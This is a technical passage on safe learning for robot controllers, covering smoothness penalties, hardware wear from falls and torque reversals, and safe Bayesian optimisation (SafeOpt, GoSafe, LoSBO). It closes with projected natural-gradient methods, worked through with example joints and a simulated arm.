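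Their remedy, called CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), subtracts two penalties from the objective:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

The first penalty grows when the action changes between consecutive time steps. In the second, s̄ₜ is a random state close to sₜ, so the penalty grows when small differences in the measured state cause large differences in the action, which is the network's equivalent of a high gain. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of each penalty. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which develops a later penalty of this kind, notes that the first penalty had more influence on smoothness in the CAPS experiments.

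Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS with four learning algorithms on four simulated tasks and got smoother actions in every combination, though the return was sometimes slightly lower. They then used it to train controllers in simulation for a real quadrotor drone. Controllers from an earlier project had made the drone's motors oscillate so rapidly that they overheated, and some had made it unflyable. With CAPS, the drone used almost 80% less power and its control signal was 96% smoother by the paper's measure. The CAPS controllers also trained with a simpler reward, so the penalties may not account for the whole improvement.

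CAPS smooths the policy, but the program still adds exploration noise to its actions during training. Raffin and colleagues point out that this limits CAPS to training in simulation. Their method, the state-dependent noise described earlier (generalized state-dependent exploration, or gSDE), smooths the exploration itself. The noise is a random function of the features in the network's last layer, so the command changes gradually as the robot moves. On four simulated walking and running tasks, redrawing the function every eight steps lowered a measure of abrupt action changes by 15 to 33% compared with independent noise. The average return was higher on three tasks and lower on the fourth.

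The clearest evidence of damage came from Raffin and colleagues' elastic robot neck, which four tendons pull into position. The program adjusted the pull on each tendon 30 times a second, by at most 5 newtons each time, and kept it between 10 and 40 newtons. The team first tried independent noise but had to stop early because the rapid commands were damaging the tendons, which would have broken from friction on their bearings. They then trained one controller for two hours with gSDE and another for two hours with independent noise smoothed by a low-pass filter. Both reached the target poses about equally well, but the one trained with the filter was nearly twice as jittery.

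### Falls, footsteps and collisions

Both the motor and impacts put load on a joint. When a foot hits the ground, the leg stops suddenly while the rotor inside the motor is still spinning, and the gear teeth have to stop it. In LEO's motors, the rotor turns 193 times for each turn of the joint, which multiplies its inertia at the joint by 193², or about 37,000. As a result, a very light rotor is nearly half as hard to turn as the whole leg. A blow to the leg loads the teeth in the same way, even if the motor is off.

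The force of a fall depends on the stopping distance. If a robot's body drops half a metre and stops within 5 millimetres, the average force is roughly 100 times its weight. Foam that compresses by 25 millimetres reduces this to about 20 times. According to Meijdam, LEO needed around 5,000 falls to learn a stable gait, so the effects of even well-cushioned falls accumulated.

Rewarding speed can make a robot's feet hit the ground harder. In simulations by Koryakovskiy and colleagues, correlated noise at every step produced the highest return but also a gait with high leg lifts. Just before heel strike, the leg moved at 0.87 metres per second, compared with 0.66 after ordinary random exploration. That is about 74% more kinetic energy, although the averages come from only five runs each and their ranges overlap. Noise doesn't always lead to high leg lifts. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*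 (2025), a real robot learned to walk over 300 short trials under constant random exploration and settled on short steps with little foot lift, which helped it stay upright.

Training in simulation can spare a robot the falls and collisions of early learning, but the resulting policy can still damage the hardware. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained a policy in simulation for small humanoid robots to play one-against-one football, then ran it on real robots without further training. The robots walked at 0.57 metres per second, almost three times as fast as with the scripted controller, by leaning forward, pushing off from the edges of their feet and landing on their heels. High forces in the knees at ground impacts can damage the robot, so the training reward included a penalty on knee torque.

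The penalty targets the load directly, which a limit on motor commands would not have done. In a test where the robot started on the ground, it got up and kicked the ball in all 50 attempts. But how well such a penalty works depends on how accurately the simulator models impact forces. Like any penalty, it also weighs damage against speed and goals instead of setting a limit on damage.

### What protective hardware prevents

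Engineers protected robots from overload long before robots could learn. Each kind of protection prevents some damage, so one could argue that good hardware makes constraints on learning unnecessary.

A torque limit keeps the motor's own torque from overloading the joint and limits heat, but it doesn't stop the torque from reversing. A command that alternates between +20 and −20 newton-metres at every step stays within a limit of 20. In the bench test, the gearboxes that failed had the same voltage limit as the ones that survived, and the neck's tendons were damaged although their pull never left the permitted range. A torque limit also can't reduce the load from a fall, because that load comes through the limb.

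An emergency stop cuts the power when a person or a sensor detects a problem. It can prevent a burnt-out motor, and stopping the experiment saved the tendons of the neck. Gear fatigue gives less warning, and Meijdam had to interrupt his tests regularly to inspect the gearboxes by hand because he found gear failure hard to detect automatically. Cutting the power can also cause damage, since a legged robot usually falls without it.

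A clutch slips when the torque exceeds a set value, so it protects the gears from rare extreme blows, such as a fall onto an outstretched arm. But it has to hold during normal work. A clutch in LEO's hip set to slip at 7 newton-metres would still transmit every full-voltage reversal, which has a calculated peak torque of 5.8 newton-metres, and the gear teeth would wear as before.

Elastic parts spread an impact over a longer time. LEO had foam pads on its body, rubber bands under its feet and elastic couplings at its hips and knees, but it still broke after five minutes of learning from scratch. Softer couplings give limited protection against torque reversals, because the formula for T_peak still gives a peak of 2T when the coupling is infinitely soft. For LEO's hip, such a coupling would lower the peak from 5.8 to 5.0 newton-metres and nearly double the life of the gear teeth, whereas reversing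 at a third of the voltage would make them last about 30 times as long.

Soft couplings also make learning harder. LEO's sensors measured the motor side of each coupling, so the program had no exact measurement of the limb's position or speed. Meijdam describes the couplings' softness as a compromise, because softer ones would have protected the gears better but left more of the robot's state unmeasured. Stronger gears avoid the compromise, and Koryakovskiy and colleagues note that hardened steel withstands reversals better than aluminium.

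The strongest case for solving the problem in hardware is a table-tennis robot. *Learning to Play Table Tennis From Scratch Using Muscular Robots* (Büchler et al., 2020) trained an arm driven by air-filled artificial muscles instead of geared motors. A random policy acted directly on the low-level controls for thousands of trials, with a reward for hitting the ball fast and no safety constraint in the algorithm. The muscles are soft and yield to outside forces, which kept the arm within a safe range of motion. The arm learned to smash balls at an average of 12 metres per second.

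That arm's hardware served as a constraint. But the arm was mounted on a frame and couldn't fall, whereas a walking robot with soft legs can still hit its head on the floor. Air muscles are also hard to control precisely, and an engineer can't simply fit them to a humanoid built around geared motors. Softness alone doesn't guarantee safety either, since the neck that independent noise nearly ruined was elastic too.

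## How a safe set of parameters is found

An engineer can work out the safe set from a model of the robot before learning starts, or the learning program can build the set on the robot, starting from a controller that already works. Working out the set in advance requires no trials, but the result is only as accurate as the model. Building it on the robot requires no model of the dynamics, but the program must have a limit on how fast safety can deteriorate as the parameters change. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can know that limit.

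### Limits worked out in advance

The simplest safe set gives each gain a range. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, class ranges as "known constraints", which a program can check without running the robot. But ranges treat each gain separately, while stability usually depends on combinations of gains. The stable gains of the two-gain joint fill a triangle, and the largest rectangle that fits inside it, with k_p up to 200 and k_d up to 10, covers only half of it. (The figures for this joint are again the author's own arithmetic.)

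With a model, the engineer can compute the stable region itself. Many industrial controllers are PID controllers, which add to the two PD gains a third gain, k_i, that multiplies the accumulated error. This term stops gravity from holding the joint slightly off target. If the controller acts continuously and the joint has the same inertia of 1 kg·m² as before, the error x obeys

x‴ + k_d x″ + k_p x′ + k_i x = 0

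where each prime stands for a rate of change. By the Routh–Hurwitz test, a textbook condition on the coefficients, the joint is stable exactly when all three gains are positive and k_i < k_p k_d.

Stable gains can still overload the motor. Suppose the engineer expects the two-gain joint to stay within 0.1 radians of its target and below 1 radian per second, and wants at most 20 newton-metres of torque. With positive gains, the torque is largest when the joint is 0.1 radians off target and moving away at full speed. Together with small lower limits on the gains and a margin on stability, this gives four linear inequalities:

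−k_p ≤ −1
−k_d ≤ −1
k_p + 20k_d ≤ 399
0.1k_p + k_d ≤ 20

The inequalities have the form Aθ ≤ b, with one row of A and one entry of b for each line. The torque limit removes half of the stable triangle, including the gains (100, 12), which could require 22 newton-metres in the worst case. If the joint starts at rest 0.1 radians off target, the same gains never require more than 12 newton-metres. The limit also depends on the expected ranges of error and speed, but the inequalities don't keep the joint within those ranges.

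A Lyapunov function can close this gap. It is a function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every time step, much like energy in a system with friction. For the two-gain joint, one candidate is

V = 2x² + 0.01v²

Substituting the joint's equations of motion shows that V falls at every step, from every state, exactly when the gains lie inside an ellipse:

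((k_p − 66.7)/66.7)² + ((k_d − 10)/5.77)² < 1

All gains in the ellipse are stable and keep the motion within known bounds. If the joint starts at rest 0.1 radians off target, V starts at 0.02 and can't rise, so the error never exceeds 0.1 radians and the speed never exceeds 1.42 radians per second. Within these bounds, the gains (100, 12) need at most 19.7 newton-metres. The Lyapunov function therefore allows gains that the cruder torque limit ruled out, and it requires no guess about the speed. Switching between two settings can make a joint unstable even if each is stable on its own, but the program can safely change gains within the ellipse during a movement because V falls under every setting there.

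However, the ellipse covers only 30% of the stable triangle and leaves out some stable gains, such as (200, 5). A different Lyapunov function would certify a different region, so an engineer who knows roughly where the good gains lie can choose a function to cover them.

Errors in the model carry over to all these sets. If the arm puts down a tool and its inertia drops from 1 to 0.8, the same torque accelerates it 25% more, which has the same effect as raising both gains by 25%. The gains (100, 12) then act like (125, 15), which are unstable. To keep the arm stable at any inertia of 0.8 or more, the engineer has to tighten the condition k_p + 20k_d < 400 to k_p + 20k_d < 320, which removes 36% of the triangle's area.

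### Why two stable controllers can have an unstable average

The triangle and the ellipse are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of their points stays inside. A set of stabilising gains need not be convex, as a single PID joint shows. The gains (k_p, k_d, k_i) = (20, 4, 60) are stable because 60 is less than 20 × 4, and (100, 20, 1800) are stable because 1,800 is less than 100 × 20. Their midpoint, (60, 12, 930), is unstable because 930 is greater than 60 × 12, which is 720.

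Interaction between joints can have the same effect. Suppose a controller sets the velocities of two joints directly from their errors x₁ and x₂:

velocity of joint 1 = −x₁ + a x₂
velocity of joint 2 = b x₁ − x₂

These joints are stable exactly when ab < 1. With (a, b) = (4, 0), an error in joint 2 disturbs joint 1, but joint 2 settles by itself and joint 1 then settles too. With (0, 4), the roles are reversed. At the midpoint (2, 2), each joint disturbs the other, and if both have an error of 0.1 radians, both errors grow at 0.1 radians per second.

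*Convergence and sample complexity of gradient methods* (2019) uses matrices of this form with smaller entries, for which the midpoint approaches the edge of stability. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part II* (2024) likewise fixes the diagonal gains at −1 to show that the set it studies isn't convex. The problem also affects good controllers, since the two in the earlier example by Fazel and colleagues each remove any error completely within three time steps.

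No convex set of stable gains can contain both (4, 0) and (0, 4), because it would also contain their midpoint, which is unstable. An engineer who wants a convex safe set must therefore leave out some stable gains. One convex choice is the band −2 < a + b < 2, which guarantees ab < 1. If a and b can each range from −5 to 5, about 58% of all combinations are stable. The band contains 62% of the stable combinations but excludes both example controllers.

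Such losses grow with the number of parameters. A convex set that is 80% as wide as it could be in every direction covers 64% of the possible area with two gains, but only 11% of the possible volume with ten. Whether the loss matters depends on where the best gains are, which the engineer usually doesn't know before the search.

A set that isn't convex can still be connected, meaning that a path inside the set, possibly a curved one, joins any two of its points. *Convergence of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Control Problem in Infinite Horizon* (2024) proves that the stabilising gains in its problem form a connected set. But such proofs usually assume that every gain can vary freely. When an engineer fixes most gains and tunes only a few, or adds limits on the motion, the safe set can split into separate pieces. A program that builds its safe set outward from one controller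 may then never find the other pieces.

### SafeOpt, step by step

Sometimes there is no usable model. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned a drone with a proprietary on-board controller and time delays they had no model of. They used a modified version of SafeOpt, an algorithm Sui and colleagues had published earlier that year.

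SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores measured so far and uses it to choose the next parameters to try. The model, usually a Gaussian process, gives an estimated score μ(θ) and a standard deviation σ(θ) for every parameter setting θ. The standard deviation is small near settings the robot has tried and grows with distance from them, at a rate set by the kernel, a function the engineer chooses.

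In the original algorithm, a single score f(θ) measures both performance and safety, and a setting is safe if its score is at least a threshold h. The search starts with at least one setting that the engineer knows to be safe, because otherwise the program would have nothing safe to run. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in detail.

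After each rollout, the program computes a lower and an upper confidence bound for every setting:

l(θ) = μ(θ) − βσ(θ)
u(θ) = μ(θ) + βσ(θ)

The factor β sets how cautious the bounds are. The program also keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so a setting it has admitted stays admitted. It then adds a new setting θ′ to the safe set if some setting θ already in the set satisfies

l(θ) − L·d(θ, θ′) ≥ h

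Here d is the distance between the two settings, and L is the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope the score can have. If the measured score is 0.6 above the threshold and the slope is at most 0.05 per unit, every setting within 0.6/0.05 = 12 units is certified as safe. If noise puts the lower bound 0.1 below the measurement, the radius shrinks to 10 units.

The set can keep growing because the slope is a worst case. At the edge of the 12-unit circle, the guaranteed margin is zero, but the actual margin is usually higher. If the robot tries a setting there and measures a margin of 0.4, all settings within 8 units of it can be added to the set. Near a real safety boundary, the measured margins shrink and the set stops growing.

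The program must also divide its trials between enlarging the safe set and improving the score. It lists the safe settings that could be the best, which are those whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound. It also lists the safe settings that could enlarge the set, which are those that would make at least one new setting safe if their score equaled its upper bound. It then runs the setting from either list whose score is most uncertain, as measured by the gap between its bounds, so no one has to set a weight between the two aims.

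If L and β are correct, the robot never runs an unsafe setting, with a probability chosen in advance. The search also converges to the best setting that it can reach safely from the start. The safety guarantee covers every rollout of the search, unlike many guarantees for expected-cost methods.

### What happened on real hardware

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their version on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 quadrotor. The program tuned two gains of the controller for the drone's position along one horizontal axis, while separate controllers handled the other directions. In each five-second rollout, the drone had to move 1 metre sideways. The program could choose among 10,000 combinations of the two gains, including some that would certainly have crashed the drone.

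The starting controller was stable but performed poorly. The program first tried gains close to the controller's, then tried gains farther away to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the best region. After 30 evaluations it had found gains that gave a smooth, fast response, and none of the settings it ran had scored below the threshold. According to the paper, ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with gains that make the drone unstable, because the model was least certain about them.

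Thirty safe evaluations are encouraging but are weak evidence about rare failures. If each evaluation independently had a 5% chance of being unsafe, all 30 would still be safe about one time in five. In this version, Berkenkamp and colleagues also departed from the theory by dropping the Lipschitz constant, because in practice it would be one more number to tune. They counted any setting as safe if its lower bound exceeded the threshold, and fixed β at 2.

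Their definition of safety is also questionable. They argued that unstable controllers usually score much worse if the rollout is long enough, so a minimum score would probably exclude them. With short rollouts the difference can be small, as it was in the ten-step costs of the two-gain joint. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several constraints, so an engineer can limit tilt or speed, for example, separately from the score.

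### Separate safe regions

SafeOpt can't cross a gap between two safe regions, because every new setting has to be close to one already known to be safe. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) crosses such gaps by interrupting rollouts. Even bad settings usually take some time to cause a failure, so the program can try them and switch to better ones while the robot can still recover.

GoSafe works in three stages. It first runs ordinary SafeOpt from the usual starting position. It then varies both the starting state and the gains to learn which gains can recover the robot from which states. Finally, it tries gains from anywhere in the allowed range. If the robot approaches a state from which no tested gains are known to recover it, GoSafe switches to backup gains that can still bring it back.

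Baumann and colleagues tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances by turning a horizontal arm. The program tuned two gains. It used 20 evaluations for ordinary SafeOpt and 100 to learn where recovery was possible. In the global search that followed, it had to stop most rollouts early, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never dropped in several runs of the whole algorithm.

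A comparison method, which allows failures during the search, weighs the expected improvement of each setting by its estimated probability of being safe. It found a similarly good controller after 28 evaluations with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 evaluations with 7 failures in another. GoSafe needed more than 100 extra evaluations to avoid a handful of failures, which is worthwhile only if failures are serious. The comparison is also not quite even, because the other method's model assumed that scores change more slowly with the gains, which let it explore faster.

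GoSafe's safety guarantee has the same form as SafeOpt's but adds the assumption that the program can observe the state continuously. On the pendulum, measurements arrived only 50 times a second, so the program had to switch to a backup early. The method can also miss the best controller if that controller's motion passes through states from which no backup has been tested. Sukhija and colleagues (2023) later adapted the approach to systems with more dimensions in a variant called GoSafeOpt.

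### When a crash costs only a trial

If a failed rollout merely wastes time, the search doesn't need to avoid every failure. A small robot on a padded floor can fall now and then, and a program that accepts some falls can test riskier parameters. However, a crash may yield no usable score. If a robot falls half a second into a five-second test, the test doesn't measure how well it would have tracked its target.

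When a failed trial returns no score, engineers often enter a fixed penalty. Stenger and colleagues warn that this penalty has to join smoothly with the scores of successful trials, because a Gaussian process usually assumes a smooth function and a jump distorts its estimates in the safe region. One remedy is to replace the missing score with a pessimistic prediction from the model, so that the program avoids the area around the failure without fitting an arbitrary number.

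In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) built a model that learns from both successful trials and crashes. A successful trial gives a measured value of the constraint, while a crash shows only that the robot violated it. The model also estimates the threshold at which a crash occurs, so the engineer does not need to know in advance how much load or tilt is too much. They used it on a real four-legged robot learning to jump, and the result was better than manual tuning.

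A safe set learned in this way is more informative near its edge because some of the data come from beyond it, but it provides no protection while the program is collecting those data. Stenger and colleagues also describe intermediate methods that allow a fixed number of failures, after which the program must stay within its estimated safe set.

### The constant nobody knows

The guarantee of SafeOpt depends on β being large enough for the true score to stay between the confidence bounds everywhere. Fiedler and colleagues give a value that is provably sufficient:

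β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

Here δ is the permitted probability of error, R describes the strength of the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance entered in the model, and K contains the kernel values for all pairs of settings tried so far. A program can compute the second term once it has a limit on the noise. B is harder to determine. It is an upper limit on the score function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the family of functions that the kernel defines. Roughly, the norm is large for functions that vary strongly over short distances.

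Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of this norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number for B. An engineer may know that a drone becomes sluggish at low gains and shaky at high ones, but she can't work out from this whether B is 5 or 50. As far as they could tell, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt and its variants had used rules of thumb such as β = 2, 3 or 4, and the guarantee doesn't hold under such rules.

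They then tested how much this matters on 100 artificial functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10. Each algorithm ran 10,000 times on each function, with 20 evaluations per run. The table also includes their own alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO). Final performance is the share of the possible improvement above the safety threshold that the algorithm achieved.

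| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

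With the common choice β = 2, violations were rare on average but occurred in more than a quarter of runs on the worst function. An engineer tuning one robot faces a single function and can't tell whether violations will be frequent on it. She also can't solve the problem by choosing a very large B. With B at twice its correct value, SafeOpt was safe but found no new setting to explore in two-thirds of runs.

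LoSBO doesn't use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. If the robot has tried θ and measured a score y, and noise can change a measurement by at most E, LoSBO admits a new setting θ′ when

y − E − L·d(θ, θ′) ≥ h

The true score at θ is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L for each unit of distance, so the score at θ′ must be at least h. This is certain if L and E are correct. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe setting to try next, so a poor model can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. LoSBO has no proof that it will explore the whole reachable set, although Fiedler and colleagues did not see it fail to do so in their experiments.

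*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats the objection for control engineers and concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while they depend on a bound on the norm. According to Stenger and colleagues, Wischnewski and colleagues (2019) reported safety violations on hardware, which they traced to wrong settings in the Gaussian process.

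*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that the Lipschitz constant L, which LoSBO needs, is about as hard to estimate as the norm it replaces. Fiedler and colleagues answer that L at least has a plain meaning, as the most that the score can change when a gain changes by one unit. Engineers already study such sensitivities. But in the experiments above, LoSBO received a value of L computed from the test function, with 10% added for safety. No one has that function for a real robot, and the zero in the table doesn't show what happens when L is wrong.

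The two-gain joint shows how badly a measured slope can mislead. At the gains (100, 12), its infinite-horizon cost has the same slope as the 12-unit example, 0.05 per unit of k_d. An engineer who measured the slope there and had a margin of 0.6 would certify gains up to k_d = 24, past the stability limit of 15. The cost climbs steeply only just before that limit, so measurements in the safe interior give little information about the slope at the edge, and the method is supposed to avoid measuring at the edge. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L during a search where no failure is acceptable, because every measurement used for the estimate would already have to be safe.

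Other researchers still use the norm but estimate it. *PACSBO* (2024) proposes a version of SafeOpt that doesn't need the norm in advance. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* deliberately overestimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting search is safe. The earlier work it builds on had guaranteed only the estimate. This is probably the most direct answer to the objection so far, but it still needs assumptions that connect the data to the parts of the function the robot hasn't visited, because the measurements can't show a sudden drop outside the explored region.

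Some researchers argue that rules of thumb work well enough in practice. Berkenkamp and colleagues considered it usually possible to choose cautious model settings even when the exact ones are unknown, and accepted that the search would then take longer. Stenger and colleagues write that values such as β = 2 can still produce useful "cautious" behaviour. Such rules are reasonable for a laboratory drone that is easy to repair, but they are a weak basis for running a robot that can injure someone, because they provide no probability of failure.

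### Changing robots and larger parameter sets

Even a correct safe set can go out of date when a gearbox wears or a robot picks up a load. If the program can measure the load before the rollout, it can include the load in its model and compute a safe set for that load. Wear is harder to handle because old measurements gradually become less reliable. Stenger and colleagues describe work by Holzapfel and colleagues (2024), who combined safe optimisation with a test that detects when the robot has changed, and used the combined method to tune a quadcopter whose dynamics varied over time.

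The number of parameters is a more serious limitation, because SafeOpt compares settings on a grid. The drone's 10,000 combinations come from 100 values for each of two gains, and ten gains at the same spacing would give 10²⁰. Fiedler and colleagues consider such algorithms impractical beyond about three parameters. Their alternative, LoS-GP-UCB, builds on LoSBO, whose safe set is a collection of balls, one around each tested setting. LoS-GP-UCB searches inside each ball directly instead of using a grid, which makes moderately large problems computable while keeping LoSBO's safety guarantee.

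With many parameters, the robot needs far more safe trials to certify the same share of the parameter space. This is because a ball that just fits inside a cube fills less of it as dimensions are added, from 79% for a circle in a square to 0.25% in ten dimensions. Faster computation doesn't remove the need for these trials, since each one is a rollout on the hardware. Some methods avoid needing so many trials by searching along one line or within a small region at a time. Kirschner and colleagues (2019), for example, tuned a particle accelerator with a safe method based on random projections. Searching only near the current controller can also help avoid unstable settings, though closeness alone doesn't guarantee safety.

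Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers on real hardware. The great majority tuned fewer than ten parameters, and about half used the method without safety constraints or other extensions. Simulation studies of high-dimensional Bayesian optimisation typically optimise more than 100 parameters. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still lists higher-dimensional controllers and safety during tuning as research directions, and notes that controller tuning usually involves far fewer parameters than deep reinforcement learning.

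## Projecting parameters back onto the safe set

To keep the policy parameters within a known safe set, the learning program takes its usual gradient step and, if the new parameters lie outside the set, replaces them with the nearest point inside before the robot uses them. The parameters end up in the set even if the step was too long or went in the wrong direction. But which point is nearest depends on how the program measures distance, and Thomas and colleagues showed that an unsuitable measure can lead the search away from the best safe controller.

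### Two nearest points for one joint

The two-gain joint is stable when k_p + 20k_d is below 400. Suppose the engineer wants a 10% margin and tightens the limit to k_p + 20k_d ≤ 360. This example ignores the torque limit, and its figures are again the author's own arithmetic. The earlier update from (100, 12) to (140, 16), which made the joint unstable, raises the sum to 460.

A projection keeps the part of the step that runs along the edge of the safe set. If the program instead shortened the step until it fit, it would take one sixth of the step and reach the limit at about (106.7, 12.7). From there, any step that pointed even slightly outward would shrink to nothing, and the search would stop even though it could still improve by moving along the edge.

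Write the limit as aᵀθ ≤ b, with a = (1, 20) and b = 360, and let y be the point that the gradient step reached. Under ordinary straight-line distance, called Euclidean distance, the nearest safe point is

θ = y − a(aᵀy − b)/(aᵀa)

Here aᵀy − b is 100 and aᵀa is 401, so the projection subtracts 0.25 from k_p and 4.99 from k_d. The result is about (139.75, 11.01).

The gradient step raised the damping from 12 to 16, and the projection then cut it to below 12 but kept nearly all of the added stiffness. This happens because Euclidean distance gives a unit of k_p and a unit of k_d the same length, although a unit of k_d uses up 20 times as much of the limit. The shortest way back is therefore to reduce k_d and barely change k_p.

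The Fisher matrix instead measures distance by the effect on the robot's actions. With the typical error and velocity from the first section (0.1 radians and 1 radian per second, here unrelated to each other) and exploration noise with a variance of 1, the matrix is G = diag(0.01, 1). (Thomas and colleagues write G where earlier sections wrote F.) The squared distance between two settings is then 0.01 times the squared change in k_p plus the squared change in k_d, so ten units of k_p count as much as one unit of k_d. The nearest safe point becomes

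θ = y − G⁻¹a(aᵀy − b)/(aᵀG⁻¹a)

With G⁻¹a = (100, 20) and aᵀG⁻¹a = 500, the projection subtracts 20 from k_p and 4 from k_d, which gives (120, 12).

Both results lie on the limit, so they satisfy it equally well. The Fisher projection moves k_p about 80 times as far as the Euclidean one, yet it changes the torque less, typically by 4.5 newton-metres instead of 5.0. The Fisher projection also doesn't depend on the parameters' units, whereas the Euclidean one does. If the engineer had recorded k_p in tens, writing (14, 16) instead of (140, 16), the Euclidean projection would have produced the same result as the Fisher projection, which is (120, 12) in the original units.

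### Natural gradient as mirror descent

Bhatnagar and colleagues had already proposed natural actor-critics that project each update back onto an allowed set but, according to Thomas and colleagues, gave no principled way to choose the projection. Thomas and colleagues derived one by showing that the natural gradient is a special case of mirror descent, an older optimisation method that can handle constraints.

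Mirror descent treats parameters and gradients as different kinds of quantity. A stiffness gain is measured in torque per radian, but its gradient is measured in return per unit of gain, so adding them directly may not make sense. The method uses a convex function ψ to convert the parameters into the same kind of quantity as the gradient, applies the update, and converts the result back.

Thomas and colleagues chose ψ(x) = ½xᵀGx. The conversion takes the gradient of ψ, which turns the current parameters θ into Gθ. Adding the policy gradient, scaled by the learning rate α, gives

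z = Gθ + α∇J(θ)

To convert back, the method finds the x that maximises xᵀz − ½xᵀGx. The derivative is z − Gx, which is zero at x = G⁻¹z. Substituting z gives θ + αG⁻¹∇J(θ), which is the natural gradient step.

The constraint enters in the conversion back. If the parameters must stay in the safe set Θ, the method looks for the maximum only among points of Θ. Let y = G⁻¹z be the unconstrained result. Then

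xᵀz − ½xᵀGx = ½yᵀGy − ½(y − x)ᵀG(y − x)

The term ½yᵀGy doesn't depend on x, so the maximum lies at the point of Θ with the smallest value of (y − x)ᵀG(y − x). That point is the projection of y onto Θ with distances measured by G. Writing the projection as Π, the complete update is

θ_new = Π(θ + αG⁻¹∇J(θ))

Thomas and colleagues call a natural actor-critic with this update a projected natural actor-critic (PNAC). When linear inequalities Aθ ≤ b define the safe set, the projection is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with a quadratic objective and linear limits:

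minimise ½θᵀGθ − yᵀGθ subject to Aθ ≤ b

The quadratic program handles all the limits together. Mahadevan, Liu and colleagues (2014) explain in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* that repeatedly projecting onto each limit in turn also leads to a point that satisfies them all. However, it need not be the nearest such point.

On a robot, the program has to estimate G as well as the gradient. It can start with a multiple of the identity matrix and, after each action, mix in a small share of ∇ log π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s)ᵀ, the quantity whose average is the Fisher matrix. The estimate stays close to its starting value until the robot has taken enough actions, so the projection is nearly Euclidean at first.

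### Why the step and the projection have to match

A Euclidean projection is sound in itself but causes trouble when the program combines it with a natural gradient step. Suppose (120, 12) is the best setting that the joint's limit allows. The policy gradient there must point outward at a right angle to the edge of the safe set, in the direction (1, 20), because otherwise the program could raise the return by moving along the edge. If the gradient times the learning rate is (0.1, 2), the natural gradient step is G⁻¹ times this, or (10, 2). The table shows one update from (120, 12).

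| Gradient step | Point after the step | Projection | Point after the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (120.1, 14) | Euclidean | (120, 12) |
| Natural | (130, 14) | Fisher | (120, 12) |
| Natural | (130, 14) | Euclidean | (129.9, 11.5) |

In the two matched combinations, the projection undoes the step, so the search stays at the best setting. In the mismatched combination, the search moves along the edge of the safe set to a worse controller. It stops only at a corner of the set or where the natural gradient, rather than the ordinary gradient, is perpendicular to the edge.

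Thomas and colleagues prove that the natural gradient with its matched projection can stop at exactly the same points as the ordinary gradient with a Euclidean projection. The proof holds for any convex safe set and any positive definite G, so the choice of G affects the path and speed of the search but not where it can stop. At such a point, to a first approximation, no small move within the safe set raises the return. In a convex problem this is the best point overall, but the return of a robot controller may have several such points, some much better than others.

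They illustrate the mismatch with a small minimisation problem:

x₁² + 0.01x₂² − 0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂

Both variables must be non-negative and sum to at most 1. Each combination ran for 1,000 steps of fixed size, with G = diag(1, 0.01). Both matched versions found the optimum, which a hand calculation puts at about (0.06, 0.94). The natural gradient with a Euclidean projection settled on a worse solution. By the same calculation, it drifts along the edge to the corner (0, 1), where the function is −0.090, compared with −0.094 at the optimum.

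That loss is small, but the method can do much worse relative to the other points in the safe set. Thomas and colleagues point out that if the safe set were only the line segment between these two end points, the mismatched search would finish at the worst point on it.

### A simulated arm with six muscles

Functional electrical stimulation can give people with spinal cord injuries some control over a paralysed arm. Probes under the skin make the muscles contract, and a controller sets how strongly to stimulate each muscle. Arms differ in length, mass, strength and spasticity, so a controller tuned for one arm may not suit another. An earlier PD controller, tuned on a simulated arm, worked well on a person only after someone had adjusted it by hand for a spastic biceps. Policy search can make such adjustments automatically in a few hundred two-second reaches, but some patterns of stimulation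 could dislocate the shoulder.

Thomas and colleagues tested their projection on a detailed simulation of an arm with two joints and six muscles. Two muscles move the shoulder, two move the elbow, and two act on both joints. In each two-second rollout, the arm started in a random position and had to reach a random target. A PD controller with Gaussian exploration noise set the stimulation of each muscle between 0 and 1, and the reward penalised joint angle errors and high stimulation.

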